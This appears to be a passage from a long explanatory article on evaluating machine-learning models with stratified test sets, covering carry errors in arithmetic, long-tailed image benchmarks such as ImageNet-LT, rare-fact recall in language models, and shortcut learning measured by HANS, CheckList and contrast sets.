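Mistral and Gemma write one digit at a time, and nearly all their errors in these sets are in the first digit. They do badly only when the tens add up to 9, which is the only case where the first digit depends on the units. The sums in the last row involve no carry, so a test that only compared sums with and without carries would have mixed them with the easy sums in the first row.

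Weighting the five scores by their shares gives 97.2% for Gemma, close to its measured 96.5%. It gives 97.1% for Mistral, nearly four points above its measured accuracy. Either the small sets happened to be easy for Mistral, or it makes errors on random sums that the five types do not capture.

Baeumel and colleagues explain the results with a simple rule, in which the model looks only one column ahead and guesses when that column adds up to 9. They calculate that this rule would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, because it has to guess for only one of the 19 possible sums of two digits. Their calculation treats all 19 sums as equally common, which is the confusion between operands and outcomes described earlier. But 9 is the most common sum and occurs in 10% of digit pairs, so the rule would be right 95% of the time.

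With the corrected figure, the rule fits Mistral's first-digit accuracy of 94.6% but not Gemma's 97.1%. Pure guessing would also give about 50% on each of the two hard sets, and both models do much better. A fixed preference for carrying or not carrying cannot explain this, because it would raise one score and lower the other, so the models must make some use of the units digits. The results support the idea that looking too few columns ahead causes these errors, but not that the models ignore everything beyond the next column.

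The difficult case becomes more common when there are more numbers to add. With four numbers, the carry out of the units can be as large as 3, so the tens alone leave the first digit uncertain in 30% of random sums, compared with 10% for two numbers. When each prompt included one solved example, Gemma's overall accuracy fell from 98.0% on two numbers to 54.5% on four, and Mistral's fell from 96.5% to 43.7%. Carries explain only part of this drop, because Gemma's accuracy on the units digit, which doesn't depend on a carry, also fell from 99.2% to 72.8%.

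### A test set that cleared a model, within limits

Llama-3 scored at least 99% on all five sets. With an overall accuracy of 99.2%, it could still have failed on about a sixth of the sums in which a carry passes through the tens. But it answered all 100 such sums in the stratified test correctly, which makes that failure rate very unlikely.

The result applies only to 3-digit sums. Llama-3 normally treats up to three digits as a single symbol, so it produces a 3-digit answer in one step instead of digit by digit from the left. Baeumel and colleagues therefore gave it 6-digit sums, which force it to write the first three digits of the answer before the last three. They made three more sets of 100 sums: one with no carry, one with a carry from the hundreds into the thousands, and one with a carry from the tens that passes through the hundreds.

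Llama-3 did well on the thousands digit, the last digit of the first group, in the first two sets, but its accuracy on that digit fell sharply in the third. In 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, for example, the 3 depends on a carry that starts two columns to its right, in the second group.

The useful strata depended on the model as well as the arithmetic. A carry through one column summing to 9 was easy for Llama-3 within a three-digit group but difficult across the boundary between two groups. A test set divided only by carry length would have mixed these cases.

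### Carry tests that remove rules from training

A test can target carries without being stratified. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (Shintani, 2026) compares several ways of dividing the 10,000 possible sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 into training and test data. It includes a baseline that uses a lookup table instead of a neural network. For each column in the training data, the table records the two digits, the incoming carry, the answer digit and the outgoing carry, and the baseline uses these records to solve test sums column by column. A second version also assumes that swapping the two digits gives the same result.

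| How the test sums differ from training | Lookup table | Lookup table with swapping |
|---|---|---|
| Random 20% of all sums | 100% | 100% |
| Training lacks certain pairs of units digits | 0% | 85.0% |
| Training lacks certain combinations of tens digits and carry | 0% | 70.1% |
| Training lacks sustained carries | 0% | 0% |
| Training has pairs mostly in one order | 9.1% | 100% |

The contrast between 100% on a random hold-out and 0% on the carry split has a different cause from the other cases of a high score hiding a failure, though it looks similar. Two digits and an incoming carry can combine in only 200 ways, and a random 80% of the sums contains every combination that the test needs. A lookup table with all 200 entries can add correctly, however far a carry travels. If Shintani had sorted the random hold-out by type of carry, the table would have scored 100% on every type.

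The carry split changes the training data as well as the test. Suppose the training set leaves out all sums in which both columns produce a carry, such as 57 + 68. The table then has no entry for 5 + 6 with an incoming carry, so it scores zero on these sums. This is a failure to extrapolate to excluded cases, unlike the failures on scarce examples that a stratified test reveals.

The swapping column shows how much the results of such splits depend on the learner's assumptions. Knowing that a + b equals b + a raises the score from 9.1% to 100% when the missing cases differ from the training cases only in the order of the numbers, but does not raise it when the missing cases involve sustained carries. These scores help to compare what different learners can infer, but they are not estimates of how often any of them would fail after ordinary training.

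Training a model on every rule is not enough either. Shintani trained small transformers on all 10,000 sums, which covered all 200 combinations. The basic version got 92.0% of these sums right, but its accuracy fell to 0.08% when he wrote the same sums with an extra zero in front of each number, changing 49 + 07 to 049 + 007. Neither random testing nor sorting by carry would have revealed this failure, because every training and test sum had the same layout.

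After the networks had trained further on 3-digit examples, Shintani sorted their results on new 3-digit sums by carry. Sums with a carry into the hundreds column were often easier. In one group of networks, average accuracy was 70.0% on sums with such a carry and 54.1% on sums with no carry into the hundreds or thousands. The cases that seem hardest to a person are a reasonable starting point for choosing strata, but a model may do worse on cases that seem easy.

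### Rare cases when comparing two numbers

Comparing numbers is simpler than adding them, but random examples again leave out most of the difficult cases. *Shattered Compositionality* describes transformers that learned to write a greater-than, less-than or equals sign for two 4-digit numbers. The first digits usually determine the answer. Two random numbers from 1,000 to 9,999 share their first digit one time in 9, their first two digits one time in 90, and their first three one time in 900. They are equal one time in 9,000, so if the numbers were uniform, the 45,000 training examples would include only about five equal pairs.

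The researchers therefore also used a balanced mix of five equally likely groups. In the first group, no digits have to match. In the other four, the two numbers share their first digit, first two digits, first three digits or all four digits, so at least 20% of the examples are equal pairs.

For a more precise test, the researchers used pairs that differ in only one digit, such as 5,293 and 7,293. On test data with the same mix as training, the network seemed to learn to compare all four digit positions at about the same time. The one-digit pairs showed that it learned to compare the thousands digits first. After about 200 training steps, it began to make more errors on pairs that differed only in that digit, and it later recovered. The researchers suggest that the network was learning to write an equals sign when digits matched, and that the three matching digits in these pairs briefly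 outweighed the one that differed.

Fewer than one in 1,000 uniformly random pairs differ only in the thousands digit, so the setback would hardly have changed accuracy on uniform pairs.

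## Rare image classes and obscure facts: scores by training frequency

Charton trained networks on an unequal mix of divisors and tested them on an equal mix. Image recognition researchers had already done this for several years, reporting accuracy separately for classes with many, some and few training images. Researchers who test language models group factual questions similarly, by how well known the subject is or how many training documents mention the fact. In both fields, models often do worse on the rare cases, but the cause can differ from the one in arithmetic.

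### The ImageNet-LT benchmark

The 2012 version of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 classes with roughly similar numbers of training images. In *Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2019) cut it down to make ImageNet-LT ("long-tailed"). Its class sizes follow a power law, from 1,280 training images in the largest class to 5 in the smallest. The test set has 50 images of each class.

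Liu and colleagues divide the classes into three groups by number of training images. The table is based on the class and image counts in *Long-Tailed Recognition Using Class-Balanced Experts* (2020).

| Group | Training images per class | Classes | Share of training images | Share of test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many-shot | Over 100 | 391 | 77.1% | 39.1% |
| Medium-shot | 20 to 100 | 473 | 21.5% | 47.3% |
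| Few-shot | Under 20 | 136 | 1.4% | 13.6% |

The balanced test set has 6,800 images of few-shot classes, or 50 per class. A test set of the same size with the training proportions would have about 700, or five per class. Even 50 images are too few to measure accuracy on a single class precisely, because at 70% accuracy the standard error would be about 6.5 percentage points. For the whole few-shot group, it is about 0.6 points.

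The overall score on the balanced test set is the macro average over all 1,000 classes. Papers including *CUE* (2026), which proposes a new training method for unequal data, still use the same test set and groups.

As with Waterbirds, the researchers could balance the ImageNet-LT test set because they had created the imbalance themselves. The training frequencies therefore don't show how often people photograph each kind of object.

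### Results on ImageNet-LT since 2019

In 2019, Liu and colleagues trained a small standard image network on ImageNet-LT. It correctly classified 40.9% of test images from many-shot classes (over 100 training images each), 10.7% from medium-shot classes (20 to 100) and 0.4% from few-shot classes (under 20). Its overall accuracy was 20.9% on the test set, which has the same number of images for every class. If the test set had matched the training set's class proportions, overall accuracy would have been about 34%, and failing on every few-shot image would have lowered it by at most 1.4 percentage points.

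Their own method stores an average feature vector for each class and describes a new image partly as a blend of these vectors. This lets the network use features from common classes to recognise rare ones. For example, it recognised a cockerel using features that respond to bird heads, round shapes and dotted textures. Few-shot accuracy rose to 18.5%.

Recent methods start from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and captions from the web. *LT-Soups* (Aminbeidokhti, Roy and colleagues, 2025) has the best overall score in the table. It fine-tunes copies of CLIP on subsets of the training data, ranging from balanced to increasingly unequal, and averages their parameters. It then retrains only the final layer on all the data.

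| Method | Overall | Many-shot | Medium-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small standard network (2019) | 20.9% | 40.9% | 10.7% | 0.4% |
| Network with class memory (2019) | 35.6% | 43.2% | 35.1% | 18.5% |
| CLIP, all parameters fine-tuned | 73.9% | 79.8% | 71.9% | 63.9% |
| CLIP, few parameters fine-tuned | 77.0% | 80.2% | 76.1% | 71.5% |
| Model Soups (average of copies trained on all data) | 76.0% | 81.5% | 74.5% | 65.5% |
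| LT-Soups | 77.4% | 81.2% | 76.1% | 70.7% |

LT-Soups may not be the best method overall. Peng, Zhang and Cheung (2025) report in *Semantic-guided Fine-tuning of Foundation Model for Long-tailed Visual Recognition* that their method, which also adapts CLIP, consistently outperforms earlier methods.

Most of the improvement since 2019 came with CLIP. CLIP with ordinary fine-tuning scores 53 points higher than the small network, and LT-Soups adds only 3.5 points more. The newer networks are also larger, so the table does not show how much of the gain comes from pretraining alone.

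### What "few-shot" means for a pretrained model

CLIP's pretraining data usually includes many pictures of an ImageNet-LT class, even if the benchmark provides only five. CLIP scores 59.7% without any training on ImageNet-LT, according to *Unsupervised Long-Tailed Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026). Classes in the few-shot group are therefore rare in the fine-tuning data but not necessarily in the pretraining data.

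Researchers have to search web collections of hundreds of millions of images to group classes by their frequency in pretraining. *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (2024) estimates how often each ImageNet class appears in two such collections (the night snake is among the rarest) and finds that accuracy strongly correlates with this frequency. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) finds only a weak correlation for individual classes, with good accuracy even on some rare ones. The papers may disagree because the first groups classes into frequency ranges. Averaging within each range removes much of the variation between individual classes, which makes a trend look stronger.

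Another approach is to build a test set from concepts that are rare in pretraining data. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) does this with 290 of the least frequent of the 4,029 concepts its researchers searched for in a collection of 400 million images. They excluded concepts with a count of zero so that the test would cover concepts with few examples rather than none.

Models can be more accurate on rare classes than on common ones. iNaturalist 2018 contains photographs of 8,142 species, with between 2 and 1,000 training images each. Using a standard network instead of CLIP, *VICAL* (2026) reports 75.5% accuracy on many-shot species, 78.1% on medium-shot and 77.3% on few-shot. When Aminbeidokhti and colleagues fine-tuned a small number of CLIP's parameters, accuracy was 81.1% on few-shot species and 72.4% on many-shot species. Their training method compensates for class frequency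 and may overcompensate here. Some rare species may also be easier to recognise.

Pretraining also helps less when the images differ from those on the web. On a chest X-ray dataset with 20 classes, LT-Soups reached 30.9% on the few-shot group and 39.3% overall. *SciLT* (2026) finds that fine-tuning pretrained models helps a lot on ImageNet-LT, particularly for rare classes, but only slightly on iNaturalist.

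### PopQA: questions ordered by popularity

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) built PopQA, a test for rare facts. They randomly sampled facts from Wikidata, a public database that lists, for example, Florence as Dante's place of birth, and used templates for 16 types of relation to turn them into about 14,000 questions. They measured the popularity of each question's subject by its monthly Wikipedia page views, an easily obtained estimate of how often people write about it on the web.

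The researchers tested ten language models without giving them any text to consult. GPT-3 davinci-003, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, got 35% of the questions right. It got 19% of the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects right, which implies that it got about 41% of the rest right. GPT-NeoX-20B, a much smaller open model, scored 25% overall and 16% on those 4,000 questions. The larger model was therefore about 13 points better on the more popular subjects but only 3 points better on the least popular ones.

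Mallen and colleagues then gave davinci-003 each question with a Wikipedia passage chosen by a search program. Adding the passage changed the model's answer from wrong to right on 17% of questions and from right to wrong on 10%. The passage contained the right answer in 88% of the cases that improved and 14% of those that got worse. Search helped most with obscure subjects and could cause errors on popular ones, whose facts the model had often memorised.

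The researchers used this pattern in the scores by stratum to decide when to search. For each type of relation, they chose a popularity threshold and added retrieved text only to questions below it. The best version scored 46.5%, 5.3 points more than any method that treated all questions alike.

### Counting the documents behind a fact

Page views are an indirect measure of what a model was trained on. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted training documents instead. For a question about where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The count is imperfect, since in a sample of 300 documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some relevant information.

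BLOOM-176B, a large open model from 2022, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were around ten relevant training documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. This correlation alone doesn't show that more documents raised accuracy, because questions about obscure facts could be inherently harder. Two further results make that explanation unlikely.

Kandpal and colleagues trained two models with 4.8 billion parameters, one on a full collection of web text and one on the same collection without the documents related to several hundred questions. The removed documents made up about 30% of the text. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many related documents, but the two did about equally badly on questions that had few.

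The researchers also found that people who could read the relevant background text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest related documents. Language models showed roughly the same trend when given a paragraph containing the answer, so the questions about rare facts were easy once the information was available.

Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model like BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 related documents in the training data. They extrapolated from one family of models, and results from newer models suggest that scale is no longer the main obstacle for many rare facts.

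### Rare facts in models from 2025 and 2026

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separate facts a model has not stored from facts it has stored but fails to recall. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Each model answered every question eight times and passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were correct.

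A fact counts as encoded if the model can supply it when given the text just before it in the article. It counts as known if the model can answer four separate questions about it without that text. Two of the questions reverse the article's order. If the article names a band and then the club where it first played, a reverse question gives the club and asks for the band.

The table compares Gemini-3-Pro's results on facts from the most viewed and least viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages. "Thinking" means the model works through intermediate text before it answers. The third row is the product of the first two.

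| Measure | Most viewed pages | Least viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Encoded facts recalled without thinking | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| All facts encoded and recalled without thinking | 84.2% | 59.8% |
| Encoded facts recalled with thinking | 95.9% | 83.4% |

Only about 3 points of the 24-point gap in the third row come from facts the model has not encoded. The rest come from failures to recall facts it has encoded. Still, the model is eleven times as likely to have not encoded a rare fact as a common one (5.5% against 0.5%). Among the facts it has encoded, it fails to recall 36.7% of the rare ones and 15.4% of the common ones.

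The two definitions also make encoding look better than recall, because a fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds at at least one of two tasks, but counts as known only if the model answers all four questions correctly. Calderon and colleagues point out that Wikipedia covers relatively prominent facts, so models may be missing more of the facts that appear only elsewhere.

The scoring rule matters just as much in *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), which tests 32 models on 1,094 questions about rare facts with more than one verified answer. The three strongest models gave no verified answer in only 2.2% to 2.7% of cases. Complete answers were much less common, at 52.4% for the best open model with more than a trillion parameters and an average of 5.5% for open models with fewer than 10 billion.

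*Beyond Questions* (2026) shows that a model can produce more of the facts about popular subjects but also get a larger share of its statements about them wrong. GPT-5.4 produced 34% of the reference facts for the least popular subjects and 47% for the most popular (recall), but the share of its statements that were correct (precision) fell from 69% to 62%. For DeepSeek V3.2, both measures rose with popularity. Llama 4 Scout's recall was about 9% at every popularity level.

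Calderon and colleagues tested models without search, as did *Blind Men and the Elephant*, so their scores do not describe an assistant that can look things up. The PopQA measurements of search used models from 2022. Newer models may be better at ignoring misleading passages, which would reduce the harm from search on popular subjects.

### Missing information and missing rules

Nobody can work out an obscure poet's birthplace from the birthplaces of famous poets, so a model must either have read it or look it up. But Euclid's algorithm finds a GCD of 97 as reliably as a GCD of 2, and someone who knows the algorithm needs no examples of 97. A model that fails on a rare fact may therefore lack a piece of information, but failure on a rare divisor means that it lacks a general rule.

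A network can train on many examples of a rule without learning it. About 3,700 pairs in each of Charton's training epochs had a GCD of 7, yet the base-10 network still answered 1 for such pairs. If it had learned to test for divisibility by 7, it would probably have learned the GCDs 14, 28, 35, 56 and 70 at the same time. By contrast, learning one poet's birthplace does not help a network learn another's.

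The difference also affects how to read a stratum's score. Charton's base-10 network gave nearly the same output for all pairs with a given GCD, so a small sample was enough to judge the whole stratum. The 4,000 least popular questions in PopQA test separate facts, and the model's score of 19% means it answered about 760 correctly. That score estimates the chance of a correct answer to a similar question, but it does not show whether the model has learned any particular fact outside the test.

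A missing fact and a missing arithmetic rule also need different remedies. Giving the network a passage that contains the answer is often enough to supply a missing fact, but a passage about one pair of numbers does not help it with other pairs. A network that lacks the rule needs different training or a calculator.

Many failures do not fit clearly into either category. Mallen and colleagues found that models could often guess a subject's country from its name, so some rare facts can be inferred. Recognising a rare image class takes both general visual features, which a network can learn from common classes, and information about what that class looks like. The recall failures that Calderon and colleagues found are a separate problem, because the model has the information but does not produce it.

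With thinking turned off, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question followed the direction of the article and 74% when it was reversed. When the answers were multiple choice, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for most of the models. GPT-5 seems to have stored the connection between the two names but cannot always use it in both directions.

A low score on a rare stratum could come from any of these causes, and giving the model a passage that contains the answer helps to separate them. If the model still fails, missing information is not the only problem. If it succeeds, the fact may have been missing or hard to recall, and a test like the one for encoding can help to tell which.

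### The objection to equal weights

Weighting all classes equally can exaggerate the importance of classes that few users encounter. In ImageNet-LT, the few-shot classes count almost ten times as much in the test as in the training data. For a class with five training images, the factor is about 23. If users' photographs had the same mix of classes as the training data, the balanced score could lead a developer to choose the wrong model.

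The table shows the estimated overall accuracy of three CLIP-based methods on a test set with the same class proportions as the training set. The estimates use each method's accuracy on each group of classes and assume that accuracy is the same for every class within a group.

| Method | Balanced test set | Training proportions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, few parameters fine-tuned | 77.0% | 79.2% |
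| Model Soups | 76.0% | 79.8% |
| LT-Soups | 77.4% | 80.0% |

Model Soups scores a point lower than the first method on the balanced set but slightly higher with the training proportions. The differences are small, and the order could change if accuracy varied within the groups.

*A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) reports a larger trade-off. Retraining a network's final layer to favour rare classes raised few-shot accuracy on ImageNet-LT from 38.2% to 45.1%, but overall accuracy fell from 51.0% to 49.4%, so the other classes must have lost about 3 points on average. If the test set had the same class proportions as the training set, the few-shot gain would add only 0.1 points to overall accuracy, which would then fall by about 3 points or more. On Places-LT, a similar benchmark of scenes, the same change raised both few-shot and overall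 accuracy, though many-shot accuracy still fell.

Some of this trade-off is unavoidable, because the best answer for an ambiguous image depends on how common each class is in the test set. Suppose a class with 1,280 training images and one with 5 look alike, and a blurred photograph shows a pattern that is ten times as common in pictures of the rare class as in pictures of the common one. If the test set has the same proportions as the training set, the common class is the right answer about 96% of the time, because it has 256 times as many pictures. On a balanced test set, the rare class is right about 91% of the time.

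The usual reply to the objection is that results by group let readers choose their own weights. For example, someone with 60% of their photographs from many-shot classes, 30% from medium-shot and 10% from few-shot can calculate that LT-Soups should get 78.6% right.

This reply is right about reporting, but researchers still tend to rank methods by overall score on the balanced test set, so equal weights influence which methods they develop. That score also depends on how many common and rare classes the benchmark contains. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues varied the proportion of common and rare classes in a set of 100, and found that fine-tuning all of CLIP's parameters worked better when most classes were common, while fine-tuning only a few parameters worked better when most classes were rare.

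It is also not obvious how to weight the groups. In *Beyond Questions*, the most popular group contains 5% of the subjects, and the least popular contains 62%. A test that draws subjects at random therefore consists mostly of obscure ones, while a test of users' questions would probably include many more popular ones. Mallen and colleagues built PopQA partly because popular subjects often dominate existing question sets.

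A rare class can also be an important one. Gyromitra, a group of fungi that includes poisonous species, is rare in CLIP's pretraining data. Few users may ever photograph one, but mistaking it for an edible mushroom could do much more harm than confusing two kinds of goose.

Developers can leave part of the choice of how much to favor common classes until after training. Many recent methods use logit adjustment, which adds the logarithm of each class's share of the training data to its score during training and leaves it out afterwards. The network then classifies images as if all classes were equally common. If its scores are accurate enough, a developer who knows each class's share of the images users will submit can add the logarithms of those shares to the scores instead, without retraining.

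## Sentence inference: test items on which a shortcut fails

A shortcut is a simple rule that gives the right answer in most training cases but is not the rule the task requires. Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, call it "shortcut learning" when a model relies on such rules and then generalises poorly. The Waterbirds network relied on a shortcut when it classified birds by their background, and networks that read chest X-rays can do the same. If researchers can guess the shortcut, they can build a stratum of cases where it fails. A well-known test set of this kind comes from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

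### The MNLI benchmark

In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and picks one of three labels. "Entailment" means the hypothesis must be true if the premise is, "contradiction" means it must be false, and "neutral" means it could be either. For example, "Finally she turned back to him" entails "She turned to him", while "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me".

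MNLI, which appeared earlier as MultiNLI, has about 433,000 such pairs. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, took the premises from ten kinds of text, including fiction, travel guides and telephone conversations. For each premise, a paid worker wrote one hypothesis that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The three labels are therefore about equally common. The test set has 2,000 pairs from each kind of text.

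MNLI is balanced by label and genre, but not by how the words of the two sentences overlap, and the shortcuts depend on that overlap.

### Three shortcuts and the HANS test set

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models trained on MNLI learn three shortcuts. Each shortcut is to answer "entailment" whenever the two sentences share words in a certain way.

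| Shortcut | Answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Made up of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | An unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | A complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

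Each shortcut is a special case of the one above it, and all three often give the right answer. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge".

The researchers built a test set of 30,000 pairs called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). For each shortcut, they wrote five sentence templates where the shortcut gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. A program then generated 1,000 pairs from each template. HANS has only two labels, "entailment" and "non-entailment", so an answer of "neutral" or "contradiction" counts as "non-entailment".

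The test also needs pairs on which the shortcut succeeds, because without them a model that always answered "non-entailment" would score 100%. A test of long carries needs matching sums for the same reason.

### Why MNLI accuracy barely registers the shortcuts

McCoy and colleagues counted how often each shortcut is right and wrong in MNLI's 392,702 training pairs. The counts for word overlap include those for the other two shortcuts.

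| Shortcut | Pairs where it is right | Pairs where it is wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

The 261 counterexamples to word overlap are 0.07% of the training set, so failing on all such pairs would barely lower a model's natural accuracy. Researchers often test on MNLI's matched development set, which has 9,815 pairs from the same genres as the training data. If counterexamples were as common there as in the training set, it would contain only six or seven.

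There are also too few counterexamples for training to push a network strongly away from the shortcut. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A network can get these right by learning a second shortcut, which is to answer "contradiction" whenever only the premise has a negation. That leaves 128 pairs, such as "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency".

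### BERT's results on HANS

BERT, a transformer pretrained on a large amount of text, was the strongest of the four models McCoy and colleagues tested. They fine-tuned it on MNLI, and it scored 84% on the MNLI test set. On HANS, its accuracy depended almost entirely on whether the shortcut gave the right answer.

| HANS pairs | Word overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut gives the right answer | 95% | 99% | 98% |
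| Shortcut gives the wrong answer | 16% | 4% | 16% |

BERT answered "entailment" nearly every time, so it scored high in the groups where that answer is correct and low in the groups of counterexamples. Its stratified accuracy over the six groups is about 55%, close to that of a model that guessed, which would score about 50% in every group. The other three models scored between 67% and 77% on MNLI and at most 11% on any group of counterexamples.

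The scores for single templates are more uneven. In each of the following pairs, the first sentence does not entail the second. BERT was wrong on every pair like "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", but right on 39% of pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor". When the first sentence was like "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", BERT was right about half the time if the second was like "The doctor resigned", but never if it was like "The lawyer danced".

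People also find HANS harder than MNLI. Paid online workers averaged 76% on HANS, compared with 92% on MNLI in an earlier study. Three linguists, however, averaged 97% on HANS. The workers did about equally well whether the right answer was "entailment" (75%) or "non-entailment" (77%), so the shortcuts probably do not explain their errors.

### Adding counterexamples to the training data

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new pairs, built from the same templates as HANS, to the MNLI training set. BERT's accuracy then rounded to 100% in all six groups. Its MNLI accuracy rose by only 0.3 points, from 84.1% to 84.4%, which is less than the standard error of about 0.4 points for a test on 10,000 pairs. The two networks therefore had almost the same benchmark score, although one failed most of the counterexamples and the other passed nearly all of them.

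BERT could have achieved this by memorising the templates. To check, the researchers repeated the training five times, each time leaving out six of the 30 templates and testing on those six. Accuracy averaged 56% on the 15 counterexample templates, compared with 12% for BERT trained on MNLI alone. On the 15 templates where the shortcut is right, average accuracy fell from 98% to 73%.

Part of that fall seems to come from a new shortcut. In one run, none of the passive premises in the added pairs entailed the hypothesis. BERT then got every pair wrong in which a passive premise did entail the hypothesis, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors", although it had been right on all of them before. McCoy and colleagues suggest that it had learned to answer "non-entailment" whenever the premise was passive.

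The added pairs also helped on another research group's test set, which compares sentences such as "the cat is more nasty than the dog" with reordered versions. Accuracy on counterexamples rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

### One hundred runs with nearly the same MNLI accuracy

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs all started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting values of the final layer, which chooses the label.

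| Test | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI development set | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS counterexamples: word overlap | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| HANS counterexamples: subsequence | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| HANS counterexamples: constituent | 3% | 13% | 24% |
| Swapped subject and object only | 0% | 19% | 66% |

The runs also agreed closely on individual MNLI pairs. On 72% of the development set, either all 100 runs were right or all 100 were wrong.

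One could not distinguish these networks by their natural accuracy. Suppose two runs differ only on word-overlap counterexamples, where one scores 5% and the other 55%. The development set has six or seven such pairs, so the better run would get about three more right, raising its accuracy by 0.03 percentage points. Other differences between the actual runs moved accuracy by up to 1.2 points. Choosing the run with the highest accuracy would therefore help as little here as with the 1,121 addition networks.

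The range also shows that a single run is weak evidence about a type of network. BERT's 16% on word-overlap counterexamples in the first paper is one draw from a distribution that runs from 5% to 55%. Later work on the same 100 networks, described in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), found that the networks that did well on these pairs and those that failed lie in separate basins, or low-error regions, of parameter space.

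### Strata chosen by capability

HANS works only if researchers guess the shortcut in advance. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, start instead from what a model should be able to do. Their method, CheckList, lists capabilities such as handling negation, names or the order of events, and asks the tester to try up to three kinds of test for each:

- Simple sentences with a known answer, usually made from a template.
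- Changes to existing text that should leave the answer the same, such as replacing one city with another in a tweet about an airline.
- Changes that should move the answer in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame" should not make a tweet's sentiment more positive.

The last two kinds work on text that nobody has labelled, because they only compare a model's answers before and after the change.

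Ribeiro and colleagues tested commercial services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that classify text as positive, negative or neutral. All three failed on at least 90% of sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". In a two-hour study with 18 participants, those who received the list of capabilities and the template tools found 6.2 significant bugs on average, compared with 2.2 for those who received neither.

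Testing a capability can also reveal an unsuspected shortcut. A version of BERT trained to answer questions was given sentences like "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and had to name the doctor. It wrongly chose the man in 89.1% of these cases, but when the woman was not the doctor, it wrongly chose her in only 3.2%. A test with only the second kind of sentence would have suggested that the model understood negation.

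### Strata made by small edits

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) begin with items from an existing test set. Experts edit each item slightly, usually so that the correct answer changes. For example, replacing "once" with "before" in a sentence about an astronaut's career reverses the order of two events. An original item and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model is consistent on the set only if it gets every item right.

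The researchers made contrast sets for ten data sets. The table shows the results for four of them.

| Task | Original items | Edited items | Whole set right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Answering yes-or-no questions | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| Checking a sentence against two images | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |
| Deciding what a phrase refers to | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% |

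In the last task, a grammar program has to decide, for instance, whether "with" belongs to "demanded" or to "talks". It belongs to "talks" in "demanded talks with local US commanders" and to "demanded" in "demanded talks with great urgency". Random guessing would get both versions right 25% of the time. The program got both right only 17.3% of the time, because it usually chose the same word whatever followed "with". The same type of program scores 95.7% on a standard test of English grammar.

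Each contrast set is in effect a small stratum around one real item. Its writers do not need to identify the shortcut, because any rule that ignores the edited words will fail. But a failure does not show which rule the model used, so the results are harder to interpret than those from HANS. Gardner and colleagues add that contrast sets can show that a model has not learned a task but cannot confirm that it has, because experts can write only a few of the possible edits.

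### Whether template sentences are too artificial

People rarely write sentences like "The doctor near the actor danced", so a model might fail on HANS because the sentences are strange rather than because it uses a shortcut. McCoy and colleagues partly addressed this objection by choosing nouns and verbs that combine plausibly. Where a template depended on how a verb is used, they kept only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI in each relevant use. Strangeness also cannot easily explain why BERT was nearly perfect on equally artificial sentences when the shortcut gave the right answer.

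Contrast sets answer the objection more directly, because they stay close to real text and models' scores still fall. The edits did not make the film reviews noticeably harder for people, who scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited versions. MNLI also contains natural examples on which the shortcut fails. In one premise, a man leaves an animal called Whitebelly behind and borrows Gray Cloud from his uncle. In the hypothesis, which uses mostly the same words, he borrows Whitebelly. All 100 of the fine-tuned networks got this pair wrong.

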